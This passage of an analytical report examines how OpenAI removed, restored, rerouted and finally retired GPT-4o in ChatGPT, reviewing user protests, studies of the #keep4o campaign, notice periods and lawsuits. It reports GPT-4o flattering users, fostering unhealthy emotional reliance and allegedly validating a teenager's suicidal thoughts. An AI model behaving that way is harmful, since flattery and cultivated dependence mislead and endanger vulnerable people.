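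OpenAI has a reasonable defense. It built these tests from conversations that its models had handled badly, so the failure rates are far higher than in ordinary use. In the A/B test, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly better than the October model on mental health and worse on emotional reliance, but both results had low statistical confidence. It also beat the August version of GPT-5 by a wide margin on both tests. And OpenAI had never promised that any regression would stop a release. But it had said that it would block launches based on imperfect measurements even when A/B tests looked good. Here, scores on a prepared test fell, the live data were ambiguous, and OpenAI launched the model anyway. The addendum doesn't state how large a fall would have blocked the launch. It also doesn't give a score for sycophancy, although the GPT-5 system card had done so three months earlier.

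The tests have since become more demanding. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes simulated users who respond to the model over a long conversation, which is closer to the situation in which people came to harm. GPT-5.5 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, though the difference was not statistically significant, and OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses during its live experiments. The card's safety chapter doesn't report a separate score for sycophancy either, so outsiders can't use it to compare the 2026 model with GG.

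Outsiders can't check OpenAI's promise to favor long-term satisfaction over short-term feedback, because the company does not publish how much weight it gives each reward signal. Its commercial measures have not obviously changed. It still tracks whether people return, a measure its spokesperson Hannah Wong defended to the New York Times as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. An internal memo that October included a target for more daily users.

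## The removal and return of GPT-4o at the GPT-5 launch

In April 2025, users complained that GPT-4o flattered them, and OpenAI withdrew the update responsible. In August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users protested because they felt they had lost a colleague or a friend. The version they wanted back was probably the one OpenAI had restored in April, which Altman said was still too flattering. Within about a day, he promised to bring GPT-4o back for some users.

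### The launch

On Thursday 7 August 2025, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5 and made it the default model for all logged-in ChatGPT users. It also retired eight older models from the app without notice, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3. Willison (2025) wrote in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the old models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, and that conversations begun in GPT-4o reopened in GPT-5. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. Lai dates the change to 6–7 August, but press reports and the release notes that Willison quotes give 7 August.

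OpenAI said it removed GPT-4o to make ChatGPT simpler. Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told The Verge that people found choosing a model overwhelming and came for "a product, not a set of models". Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*, which quotes the interview, adds that he denied removing the model to save money.

The company had some evidence that its old menu wasn't working. On 10 August, Altman said the share of free users who used reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7% since the launch, and the share of Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, from 7% to 24%. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Willison (2025) took the low starting figures as a sign that few people had used the menu to switch from GPT-4o, which the router now did for them.

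But the change also took the choice of models away from people who had been using it. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) reproduces a Reddit post by someone who had used GPT-4o for creative work, o3 for logic and GPT-4.5 for writing, and who cancelled a Plus subscription when they all disappeared overnight. Other users had relied on the models for companionship or emotional support. One Reddit user called GPT-4.5 their only friend. Another, whose post received 10,000 upvotes according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

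The router also broke for part of the first day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" than it was. ChatGPT Plus subscribers were limited to 200 messages a week with GPT-5's reasoning version. Some people suspected that the router was sending their questions to cheaper models.

On Friday 8 August, Altman and several colleagues took questions on Reddit. According to TechRadar's *We hear you*, the most persistent theme was grief for GPT-4o, and one user told them that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

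### When GPT-4o came back, and for whom

Reports give different dates for the reversal, largely because OpenAI restored GPT-4o in stages. On Friday 8 August, Altman wrote in a Reddit comment, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and said that the model would return for Plus users and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support it. Willison (2025) records the comment at about 11:54 a.m. Pacific time and reproduces a post on X in which Altman made the same promise. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) also reported the promise on 8 August.

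Platformer and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Brings Back Fan-Favorite GPT-4o After a Massive User Revolt* both date the announcement of GPT-4o's return to Sunday 10 August. That date is too late for the first promise, which others had published two days earlier. Both describe the return together with higher usage limits, so they probably treated several days of posts as one announcement.

GPT-4o returned over the weekend. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025), updated on 9 August, reported that users could switch on "legacy" models in ChatGPT's settings. Dana (2025) wrote in *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that the model appeared for some accounts and vanished again on 9 August, and that many Plus users never saw the option. Nobody has verified this, but a hurried rollout could easily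 look that way to users.

On Tuesday 12 August, Altman announced that GPT-4o was back in the menu by default for all paid users. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025) embeds a copy of a post from that day stamped 13 August, a difference that time zones would explain. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed the model, but did not specify how much. Turley said the company would expand the more predictable schedule it already gave enterprise customers.

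VentureBeat reports that Plus, Pro, Team, Enterprise and Edu plans got GPT-4o by default. Some subscribers to these plans may never have lost it. GPT-5 had not reached Enterprise and Edu accounts at launch. The release notes made no exception for Pro, the $200-a-month plan, but Dana listed Pro and Team among the accounts that still had GPT-4o on 9 August. However, one person in Lai's sample complained of being stuck on a team account without it.

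Free users never got GPT-4o back, although it had been the default model for most of them until that Thursday. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 700 million and its paying subscribers at an estimated 5 million. The subscriber estimate is doubtful, but even if it were four times as high, fewer than 3% of users could have chosen GPT-4o after 12 August. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* (2025) objected that the $20 price would shut out many vulnerable people who had lost a companion.

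People with technical skill could still build a private version through the API, and Fortune (2026) found some doing this when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following February. They may not have gotten the model they remembered, because the last fixed version available to developers dated from November 2024.

### What the protesters said

Lai conducted one of two studies of the complaints, collecting English-language posts on X that contained the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. Removing exact duplicates left 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read all the posts and agreed on ten codes for the views they expressed. About 13% of the posts expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, meaning that the writer had built work or routines around GPT-4o. About 27% expressed relational attachment, such as treating the model as a friend or partner, and 6% expressed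 both. Most posts, 59%, received none of the ten codes, so a typical post may have been little more than a slogan.

Lai also tested why private disappointment became a campaign. Lai used lists of words to score each post from 0 to 3 for how strongly it described a loss of choice, with 3 for words like "forced" or "imposed". Language about rights, consent or having a say appeared in 51.6% of the posts that scored 3 but in only about 15% of the rest. Language of grief and friendship did not increase in the same way. In Lai's interpretation, people who felt that OpenAI had imposed the change were more likely to make demands about how it treats its users, whereas the loss alone led to mourning.

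The result is suggestive, but it depends on 31 posts, 16 of which used the language of rights. Lai acknowledges this and claims only an association. The accounts in the sample averaged nearly four posts each, so the 31 posts could come from even fewer people. The two measures are also close in meaning, since anyone who writes that a company "forced" something on them is already complaining about how it made the decision. A more basic limit is that people who liked GPT-5 or didn't care had little reason to use the hashtag, so the study can't show what share of ChatGPT's users wanted GPT-4o back.

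*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared Japanese and English reactions. Naito gathered 150 posts from 8 and 9 August, more than 90% of them from X, by searching for terms like "4o" instead of a campaign hashtag. He classified 58 of the 74 Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the 76 English posts (38%) as expressing emotional attachment. The English posts contained more jokes, insults and criticism of OpenAI as a company.

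Naito attributes the difference to culture, citing the psychological theory that people in East Asia tend to define themselves through relationships more than Westerners do. He can't test this with his data. Japanese and English speakers may use X differently, and a search can pick up different kinds of people in each language. Naito also put ambiguous cases in the more emotional category, which would raise the share for attachment.

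Another weakness in the coding is that Naito classified the posts himself, with GPT-5 as a second coder, and settled the disagreements. He reports a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.82. But the coders disagreed on 27 of 150 posts, so 82% is their raw rate of agreement. With the category sizes he reports, kappa should be closer to 0.7. That is still respectable, and the gap between the languages is wide enough that some miscoding probably wouldn't eliminate it.

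Both studies suggest that many protesters had lost something they considered personal, and that work-related complaints were also common. Neither measured the protest's effect on OpenAI, and Lai writes only that a policy change followed it.

### Why OpenAI gave way

The best evidence that the complaints caused the reversal is that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to them quickly and on Reddit, where users were complaining. OpenAI had just retired GPT-4o with no sign that it meant to bring it back. About a day later, in a discussion full of demands for the model, Altman agreed to restore it and thanked users for "the passion". The Verge, as quoted by OODA Loop, reported that Altman himself made the decision after people protested on Reddit and X. The following January, OpenAI (2026) gave much the same explanation, saying that "a subset of Plus and Pro users" had needed more time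 to move work such as creative brainstorming and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Altman had also called the sudden removal a mistake, which makes this explanation more credible.

It is less clear what OpenAI feared would happen if it refused to restore GPT-4o. Subscribers could cancel, and in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, Ticong (2025) found several people in the Reddit discussion who said they had done so in protest. Other reporters quoted similar posts, but none of these reports gives a total. Since people can threaten to cancel without doing so, the useful figures, which OpenAI would have had, are the number of Plus cancellations on each day from 7 to 12 August, the number in an ordinary week, and how many of the people who left came back once GPT-4o returned.

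The figures Altman gave don't settle the matter. On 14 August he and other executives had dinner with ten reporters in San Francisco. The Verge quoted him as saying that API traffic had doubled in 48 hours and that ChatGPT was reaching a new high of users every day. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* says that API revenue had doubled, not traffic. Its reporter relied partly on handwritten notes because the restaurant was loud, and the two outlets also differ slightly on Altman's admission that OpenAI had "screwed up" parts of the launch. API revenue comes mostly from developers, and a count of daily users includes free users, so both could rise while thousands of Plus subscribers left.

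The sums at stake were probably small. If 50,000 Plus subscribers had left for good, OpenAI would have lost $12 million a year, or about 0.06% of its expected revenue. SiliconANGLE reports that the company expected annualized revenue of more than $20 billion by the end of 2025. Lai also noticed that people posting under the hashtag seldom talked about moving to another company's model, because many thought their companion existed only inside ChatGPT. However, people who had already left would have had less reason to keep posting.

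Embarrassment seems to explain OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o better than lost revenue does. Platformer called the protest the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history, and it came in the week when the company wanted people to talk about GPT-5. The complaints were easy to understand, and OpenAI's critics were glad to repeat them. But the two motives are hard to separate, since a company that looks bad in public may expect to lose customers later.

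Another possible explanation is that people blamed GPT-5 for a broken router and tight limits, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o to calm them down. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that many people thought the router was the real problem. It probably made the protest larger. But OpenAI addressed those faults separately. On 8 August it said that GPT-5 would seem smarter from that day and that it would double Plus users' limits, and by 12 August it had raised the weekly limit on reasoning messages to 3,000. If the faults had been the whole problem, OpenAI would have had little reason to put a retired model back in every paying user's menu four days after announcing the first fixes.

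Restoring GPT-4o was also easy. OpenAI was still running it for developers through the API, so it mainly had to put the model back on ChatGPT's menu, whereas in April engineers had needed about a day to bring back older weights. That may be why Altman could promise the model's return in a Reddit comment. OpenAI was short of the specialized chips that run its models, but messages sent to GPT-4o mostly replaced messages to GPT-5, so bringing it back added less computing load than it might seem.

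OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4.5 suggests that cost mattered. That model also had devoted users, but Altman restored it only for Pro subscribers because, he said, it "costs a lot of GPUs". Free users, who were so numerous that any model would have been expensive to offer them, got neither model back. The protest seems to have changed OpenAI's mind, while cost and willingness to pay determined what it restored and for whom.

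Windows Central suggested that OpenAI removed GPT-4o to sell it back to people for $20 a month, but there is no evidence of such a plan. The model did end up as a paid feature, and some free users presumably subscribed to get it. But a company planning this would hardly have started by taking the model away from people who were already paying, and Altman's promise to Plus users fits an improvised reversal better.

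### Altman on attachment

In a long post on X, Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular AI models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and that OpenAI had been tracking it for about a year. He presented this as his current thinking, not as company policy. Windows Central's embedded copy dates the post to 11 August, and Kellogg (2025) reproduces it from screenshots in *Bluesky Thread*.

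Altman's post distinguishes helpful from harmful dependence on ChatGPT. He had no objection to people relying heavily on it as a kind of therapist or life coach if they were getting good advice and growing more satisfied with their lives over years. He thought it was bad if they felt better after each conversation while the model nudged them away from their longer-term wellbeing, or if they wanted to use it less but felt unable to. He wrote that most users could tell reality from role-play but a small percentage could not, and that treating adults like adults would sometimes mean pushing back on them.

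His apology in the same post was narrower. He called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that users "depended on in their workflows", which covers the smaller of Lai's two main groups but not the people who were grieving. At the dinner he said that only a very small percentage of users had parasocial relationships, the one-sided bonds that people more often form with celebrities, and that he had felt "not an ounce" of grief over GPT-4o himself. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*, quotes his estimate that "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT. With 700 million weekly users, 1% would be 7 million people and 0.1% would be 700,000. Altman didn't say how OpenAI had counted them or what it considered unhealthy.

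An OpenAI employee who posts as roon was more worried. He wrote that the attempted removal had shown him strange things happening on a scale he hadn't appreciated. He had received many messages asking for GPT-4o's return, and thought GPT-4o had clearly written a lot of them. Another user replied that the scary part was that GPT-4o hadn't written them.

### Responsiveness or a concession on safety

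The reversal gave paying users back the option of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had taken away. GPT-4o was the more pleasing model, at least to the people who chose it, but it was less safe by one of OpenAI's own measures, scoring nearly three times as high as GPT-5's fast model on a test of sycophancy. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI had also publicly admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

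There is a good case that restoring GPT-4o was still a proper response to users. OpenAI had not removed it on safety grounds. By Turley's account the company wanted a simpler product, and customers are entitled to object to that. Daring Fireball called GPT-4o's manner phony and said the people mourning it needed help, but agreed that subscribers could reasonably expect some notice. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison reports, welcomed more careful answers to personal questions but pointed out that losing the model without warning could hurt people who already relied on it for life advice. GPT-5 also remained the default for everyone, so only people who paid and deliberately chose GPT-4o got it.

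The argument that bringing back GPT-4o was a safety concession begins with who switched back to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one user in 200 is at risk of an unhealthy dependence on GPT-4o, and that such people are ten times as likely as others to switch back. About one in 21 of those who switched would then be at risk. An optional model can concentrate risk in this way, even though the total number of people exposed to GPT-4o must have fallen sharply once it stopped being the default. OpenAI required only a subscription to use it, which does not protect someone who is becoming dependent. Neither Altman's promise on 8 August nor his announcement four days later mentioned any new safeguard for people who went back.

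Naito also worries about precedent. He argues that once enough people are attached to a model, any later change to it, even one made for safety, will feel like losing a companion, and companies may keep an old model running to avoid the anger. The events of August fit his argument, since users' attachment to GPT-4o made it hard for OpenAI to keep a change it had made for simplicity. Naito recommends gradual rollouts, published schedules and a short period in which people can use both models.

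A fixed end date would probably have been the best answer to the dispute. People who had built their work around GPT-4o needed time and warning, and Platformer proposed a minimum of several months. A fixed date would have provided both and given users who were attached to the model time to adjust, without committing OpenAI to offer a model it considered flawed for as long as people wanted it. Instead, Altman said OpenAI would watch usage, and Turley said the company might keep GPT-4o if there was no major reason to remove it. OpenAI went on to reroute some sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o, and retired it from ChatGPT six months later.

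Usage was a poor test by Altman's own standard, because it doesn't show whether someone gets good advice from GPT-4o or can't stop talking to it. His post pointed to a better measure, since ChatGPT could ask people how they were progressing toward their short- and long-term goals. Neither of his announcements about GPT-4o made its future depend on the answers.

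## How OpenAI restricted, replaced and retired the restored GPT-4o

After OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users in August 2025, the model stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. During that time OpenAI began sending some GPT-4o users' messages to other models and released two new models that it hoped would supply the missing warmth. It then withdrew GPT-4o on 15 days' notice. Users protested again, with more posts than in August, but OpenAI went ahead.

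### Safety routing

On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which the system detected signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI argued that reasoning models follow its safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to trick.

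By late September subscribers were complaining about GPT-4o's answers. On 27 September Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the answers had changed because a new router was choosing a model for each message (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). If a user had selected GPT-4o and wrote something that the system classed as sensitive or emotional, GPT-5 or a reasoning model could answer that message, and GPT-4o could answer the next one. Users could ask ChatGPT which model was active.

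The Decoder pointed out that the scope had grown. The plan of 2 September gave acute distress as its example, while Turley's statement covered any conversation that touched on sensitive or emotional topics. Few conversations involve acute distress, but emotional conversations were a large part of what people had wanted GPT-4o for. The router would have made little difference to someone drafting marketing copy, but a user who talked to GPT-4o about a dead husband would have lost it in the conversations that mattered to them. OpenAI had restored the model as promised, but it had then taken back much of what the most attached users gained from it.

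The safety case for this was reasonable, since OpenAI had restored the more sycophantic model without announcing any new protection for the people who chose it. According to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, a news report from that September, many experts and users welcomed the change, but others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children.

The complaint about secrecy was harder to answer. A subscriber quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* described "silent overrides" and a model menu that had become "UI theater". Altman had said in August that ChatGPT would start to show which model was answering, Platformer reported. Showing the model's name beside each rerouted reply would have addressed most of this complaint without weakening the protection. Turley defended the system and offered no way to opt out.

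### The models that took its place

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. It later wrote that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o had "directly shaped" both, citing better personality, stronger support for creative work, a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* interpreted this as an attempt to have people adjust one model's settings instead of switching between models.

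This could work for people who liked GPT-4o's tone, but it was less likely to satisfy those who thought of GPT-4o as a particular companion, partly because OpenAI was also teaching its newer models to discourage that kind of relationship. Fortune reported that GPT-4o's users blamed GPT-5.2's additional guardrails for the difference between the two models. One wrote that any model could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four months after its launch, so anyone who had moved to it from GPT-4o had to move again.

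Many protesters went further and said that the newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tried to test this claim. A clinical psychologist wrote ten user messages for each of 14 conversations. In one, a lonely retiree becomes dependent on the chatbot, and in another, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. The researchers ran every script five times on each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, producing 2,100 replies. An AI judge then scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including empathy, crisis detection and advice safety, which means avoiding harmful advice and leaving medical questions to professionals.

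GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They differed more on safety. GPT-5-mini scored higher for detecting crises (9.20 against 8.41) but lower for the safety of its advice (9.28 against 9.70). In the conversation with the teenager, GPT-4o's crisis detection score fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini 7.64.

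The empathy result is weak evidence against the protesters. They were comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 inside ChatGPT, while the study tested a smaller model through the API. The system prompt also told every model to "be warm", so the study couldn't measure how warm each one was without that instruction. Most empathy scores were already close to 9, which left little room for one model to score higher than the others. No human checked the scores, and the first author founded the company that makes the scoring tool. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits. The crisis results are more persuasive because the gaps are much wider, although the gap for the teenager comes from five runs per model.

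Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's answers varied more, so users remembered the occasional brilliant reply and forgot the rest. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and nobody campaigned for o4-mini. Keeman and Keeman reply that few people used o4-mini for conversation, which may be true, but they can't show it with their data. A simpler explanation is that users missed something other than clinical empathy, such as GPT-4o's praise, playfulness or intimacy. A later model could then match GPT-4o on every item of a clinical rubric and still disappoint them.

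### Fifteen days' notice

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. It had already scheduled the original GPT-5 for removal the same day. OpenAI said that the improvements users had asked for were now in place, that the vast majority of usage had moved to GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It acknowledged that losing the model would frustrate some people.

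ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users* quoted Altman's August promise to give "plenty of notice". The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision "a calculated breach of trust". The notice OpenAI gave other customers is a fair standard for judging Altman's promise.

| Where GPT-4o was available | Date of notice | End of access | Days of notice |
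|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for individual subscribers | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
| Custom GPTs on Business, Enterprise and Edu plans | 29 January 2026 | 3 April 2026 | 64 |
| API, *chatgpt-4o-latest* | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 |
| API, May 2024 version | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 |
| API, August and November 2024 versions | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |

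The second row comes from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. It covers custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions. Individual subscribers, who had complained the most in August, got by far the shortest notice. They had not received even an informal warning, because when OpenAI announced the end of *chatgpt-4o-latest* in November, a spokesperson stressed that this applied only to the API. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that OpenAI had not announced a schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT at that time.

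The name *chatgpt-4o-latest* mattered to the campaign because it pointed to the version used in ChatGPT. In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to publish that month's improvements as a dated version, but according to Wu it never did. So the model people were mourning probably left the API four days after it left ChatGPT, and the versions developers could still use came from 2024.

OpenAI is also retiring the API versions of GPT-4o. Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI had shut down older GPT-4 models in the API on 23 October, the date it had set for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's deprecations page confirms that the last two versions will stop working on 14 January 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. On the same page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. It gave three months for these two versions, which is its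 minimum for specialized variants, but they are standard versions of GPT-4o. It also didn't cite its exceptions for safety and compliance. This looks like a plain breach of the company's own policy, though OpenAI may have a reason it hasn't published.

Few people objected to the January shutdown. One user complained on OpenAI's developer forum that it came "without required notice", but several weeks later the thread had 200 views and no replies.

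### What the 0.1% figure measures

OpenAI's claim that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day is probably accurate in some sense, but it counts all ChatGPT users, including free users, who had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August.

If a tenth of users pay, then of every 10,000 users, 1,000 could have chosen GPT-4o and 10 did, which is 1% of those with a choice. If only 5% pay, the share is 2%. A doubtful estimate from the previous August, of 5 million subscribers among 700 million weekly users, would put it at 14%.

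It is also unclear which users OpenAI was counting. Fortune applied the 0.1% to an estimated 100 million daily ChatGPT users and got about 100,000 people. If OpenAI meant weekly users, the figure would be at least 700,000.

Whether the 0.1% refers to weekly or daily users affects the share of paying users who chose GPT-4o as well as the total. Take 10,000 weekly users again, 1,000 of whom pay, and suppose that 600 of the paying users and 2,700 of the others open ChatGPT on a given day. If the 0.1% refers to weekly users, 10 people chose GPT-4o, or 1.7% of the paying users active that day. If it refers to the 3,300 daily users, about 3 people did, or 0.55%. These proportions are invented, but they show that the wording alone can change the share threefold. A daily count also leaves out occasional users who didn't use the model that day. If GPT-4o's users typically chose it on three days a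 week, it would have had more than twice as many weekly users as daily users.

Routing also makes the figure uncertain. "Choosing" suggests that OpenAI counted the model people selected. If it instead counted the model that answered, it would have missed some of GPT-4o's most devoted users on days when the router sent all their messages to other models. If it missed a quarter of all GPT-4o users this way, the true share would be 0.13%. Others may have stopped selecting GPT-4o because routing had made it pointless. In Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026), a three-year subscriber complains that even questions about Airbnb were getting flagged, and only when he used GPT-4o.

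Even after these corrections, GPT-4o's usage was low. Under most plausible assumptions, between half a percent and a few percent of the people who could choose it did so on a given day. But the figure is poor evidence of what users would have preferred, because OpenAI had made GPT-5 and its successors the default, restricted GPT-4o to paying customers and routed some of its conversations elsewhere. OpenAI then cited the low usage as a reason to remove it.

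### Lawsuits, cost and low use

Lawsuits may have given OpenAI another reason to retire GPT-4o. On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued the company in San Francisco. They allege that GPT-4o validated his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family, and that OpenAI rushed the model to market with features that encourage dependence. On 6 November, seven more people or families sued in California, four over deaths and three over mental health crises, making similar claims about GPT-4o's design. OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death, arguing in court that he had misused ChatGPT and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

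Liability explains the router better than it explains the retirement. OpenAI announced its routing plan one week after the Raines sued, and the plan addressed the situation their lawsuit described. OpenAI wrote that this work was already under way, which may well be true, but the lawsuit gave the company a strong reason to hurry.

Liability explains the retirement less well. OpenAI kept offering GPT-4o to subscribers for more than five months after the first lawsuit. When it did remove the model, it also removed three others that had no comparable reputation for causing harm. It let business customers keep GPT-4o in custom GPTs until April and continued to sell the 2024 versions to developers. If OpenAI had feared liability from each further conversation with GPT-4o, it would probably have moved faster and made fewer exceptions.

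However, OpenAI's silence about safety in the January announcement proves little, since a company defending lawsuits has good reason not to call GPT-4o dangerous. Some of its staff did consider it dangerous. Wu records that in November roon, the employee who had worried about users' attachment, posted that "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". He later deleted the post. OpenAI had also described GPT-5 as less likely than GPT-4o to produce unhealthy emotional reliance.

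According to eWeek, an old model has to be supported, evaluated and monitored for safety, and it clutters the app. A lightly used model is also expensive per message, because some machines have to keep it ready even when few people are using it. The retirement dates are consistent with an effort to save this money. OpenAI ended GPT-4o in ChatGPT and *chatgpt-4o-latest* in the API within four days of each other, which would have allowed it to stop running that version for nearly everyone. OpenAI wrote only that retiring models lets it focus on the ones most people use.

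Low use is the best-supported explanation for GPT-4o's retirement. In August Altman had said that usage would decide how long the model stayed, and in January OpenAI cited usage when it ended it. OpenAI deserves some credit for announcing its test in advance and then applying it, even if the company had influenced the result. It wanted to remove the model in the first place because of cost and probably liability, but it's hard to believe that it would have given users only two weeks to leave if a fifth of subscribers had been choosing GPT-4o every day. Internal documents could settle the question, and the lawsuits may eventually make some public.

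### Why the second protest failed

Only Wu measured the campaign over its whole course, collecting 61,846 original X posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 through March 2026. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were written in 38 languages. Posting first peaked in August, rose again several times, and was highest around the retirement in February.

GPT-4o mini sorted the posts into categories that Wu had written. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. A post could have two reasons. Of the roughly 27,500 posts that made a demand, 46% called on OpenAI to explain and take responsibility for its decisions and 42% called on it to restore or maintain access. About 21% objected to routing and other interference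 with the model's behavior.

These percentages are approximate. One person who had not helped write the categories recoded the reasons in 200 posts, and their agreement with a panel of five AI models was moderate to good for the main categories. Nobody has yet checked the demands this way. Like Lai's study of the same hashtag, Wu's can't show what most ChatGPT users wanted. The average account posted almost ten times, so a fairly small group could keep the campaign visible for months. Even if each of the 6,270 accounts belonged to a different GPT-4o user, they would be about 6% of Fortune's figure of 100,000.

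The volume of complaints does not explain why users got GPT-4o back in August but not in February, since there were more complaints in February. OpenAI was also just as able to give in, because it was still running the same version for developers on the day it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Several other things had changed between August and February.

In August OpenAI moved everyone to a new model at once, so people who missed GPT-4o protested alongside people with other complaints. Goldman describes developers objecting to GPT-5's performance while other users mourned a friend or therapist. By February almost everyone had moved on and forgotten the broken router and tight limits of launch week. The remaining protesters wanted something that few other customers cared about.

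The financial threat was probably smaller too, because few subscribers still used GPT-4o. Even 700,000 cancellations of the $20 plan would have cost OpenAI less than 1% of its revenue. Many campaigners also complained without threatening to leave for a competitor, so in Hirschman's terms their "voice" had little credible threat of "exit" behind it. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about switching models or finding another substitute, which fits what Lai had noticed in August.

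Restoring GPT-4o had also become riskier for OpenAI. In August, it made the company look responsive during an embarrassing launch. By February, plaintiffs in eight lawsuits blamed the model for deaths and breakdowns, and a second restoration would have kept OpenAI offering a product it was defending in court. Microsoft's refusal to loosen its image filters in 2023 was similar, because users were asking for a change that would have exposed the company to other trouble.

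Finally, OpenAI was better prepared to answer critics because it could point to 15 days' notice, two newer models and a set of personality controls, none of which it had in August. Campaigners thought the notice too short and the models inferior, but reporters could no longer write that OpenAI had removed the model overnight.

Two protests are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. The loss of wider support seems the most likely, because it also explains why the cancellations posed so little threat and why the press paid the campaign less attention than its number of posts might suggest. Legal risk probably made OpenAI less willing to compromise, but the company had little reason to compromise anyway because so few people were using the model.

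### The campaign for the weights

Some campaigners wanted a solution that did not depend on OpenAI. Wu counted 976 posts that asked for long-term preservation or independent use, including publishing GPT-4o's weights, running it on users' own machines and keeping fixed copies of past versions. That is 3.5% of the posts that made any demand, and less than a tenth of the number that simply asked for access. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, which drew four replies, also asked the company to release the weights of Sora 2, its video model, before shutting it down in September 2026.

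OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, two days before it launched GPT-5, so it is not opposed to publishing weights in general. But GPT-4o would be a harder case, because publishing its weights would let anyone run it without the router or any other safeguard. OpenAI's own tests rated the model as sycophantic, and several families blame it for deaths. Publishing the weights might also reveal technical details that competitors could use.

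There is still a good argument for preserving the model in some form. Wu recommends that companies provide ways to preserve or continue using a model when they can no longer offer it as a normal service. OpenAI could do this without publishing the weights, for instance by keeping them and giving researchers supervised access.

As of November 2026, OpenAI had announced no plan to release GPT-4o. Its deprecations page offers only one way to keep using a retired model after the shutdown date. Some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity by contacting the sales team. Everyone else loses access to the last versions on 14 January 2027. After that, researchers without such an arrangement will not be able to repeat Keeman and Keeman's comparison or test whether GPT-4o behaved as its admirers and critics claim.

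## Replika's removal and partial return of erotic roleplay

In February 2023, Luka stopped its companion chatbot, Replika, from taking part in erotic roleplay. Users protested loudly, and seven weeks after the removal Luka restored the feature, but only for people who had joined before it was removed. OpenAI, a much larger company, also faced loud protests when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT two and a half years later. In Replika's case, a regulator had also acted in the same week as Luka, and its concerns ran counter to the protesters' demands.

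### A companion with a paid romantic mode

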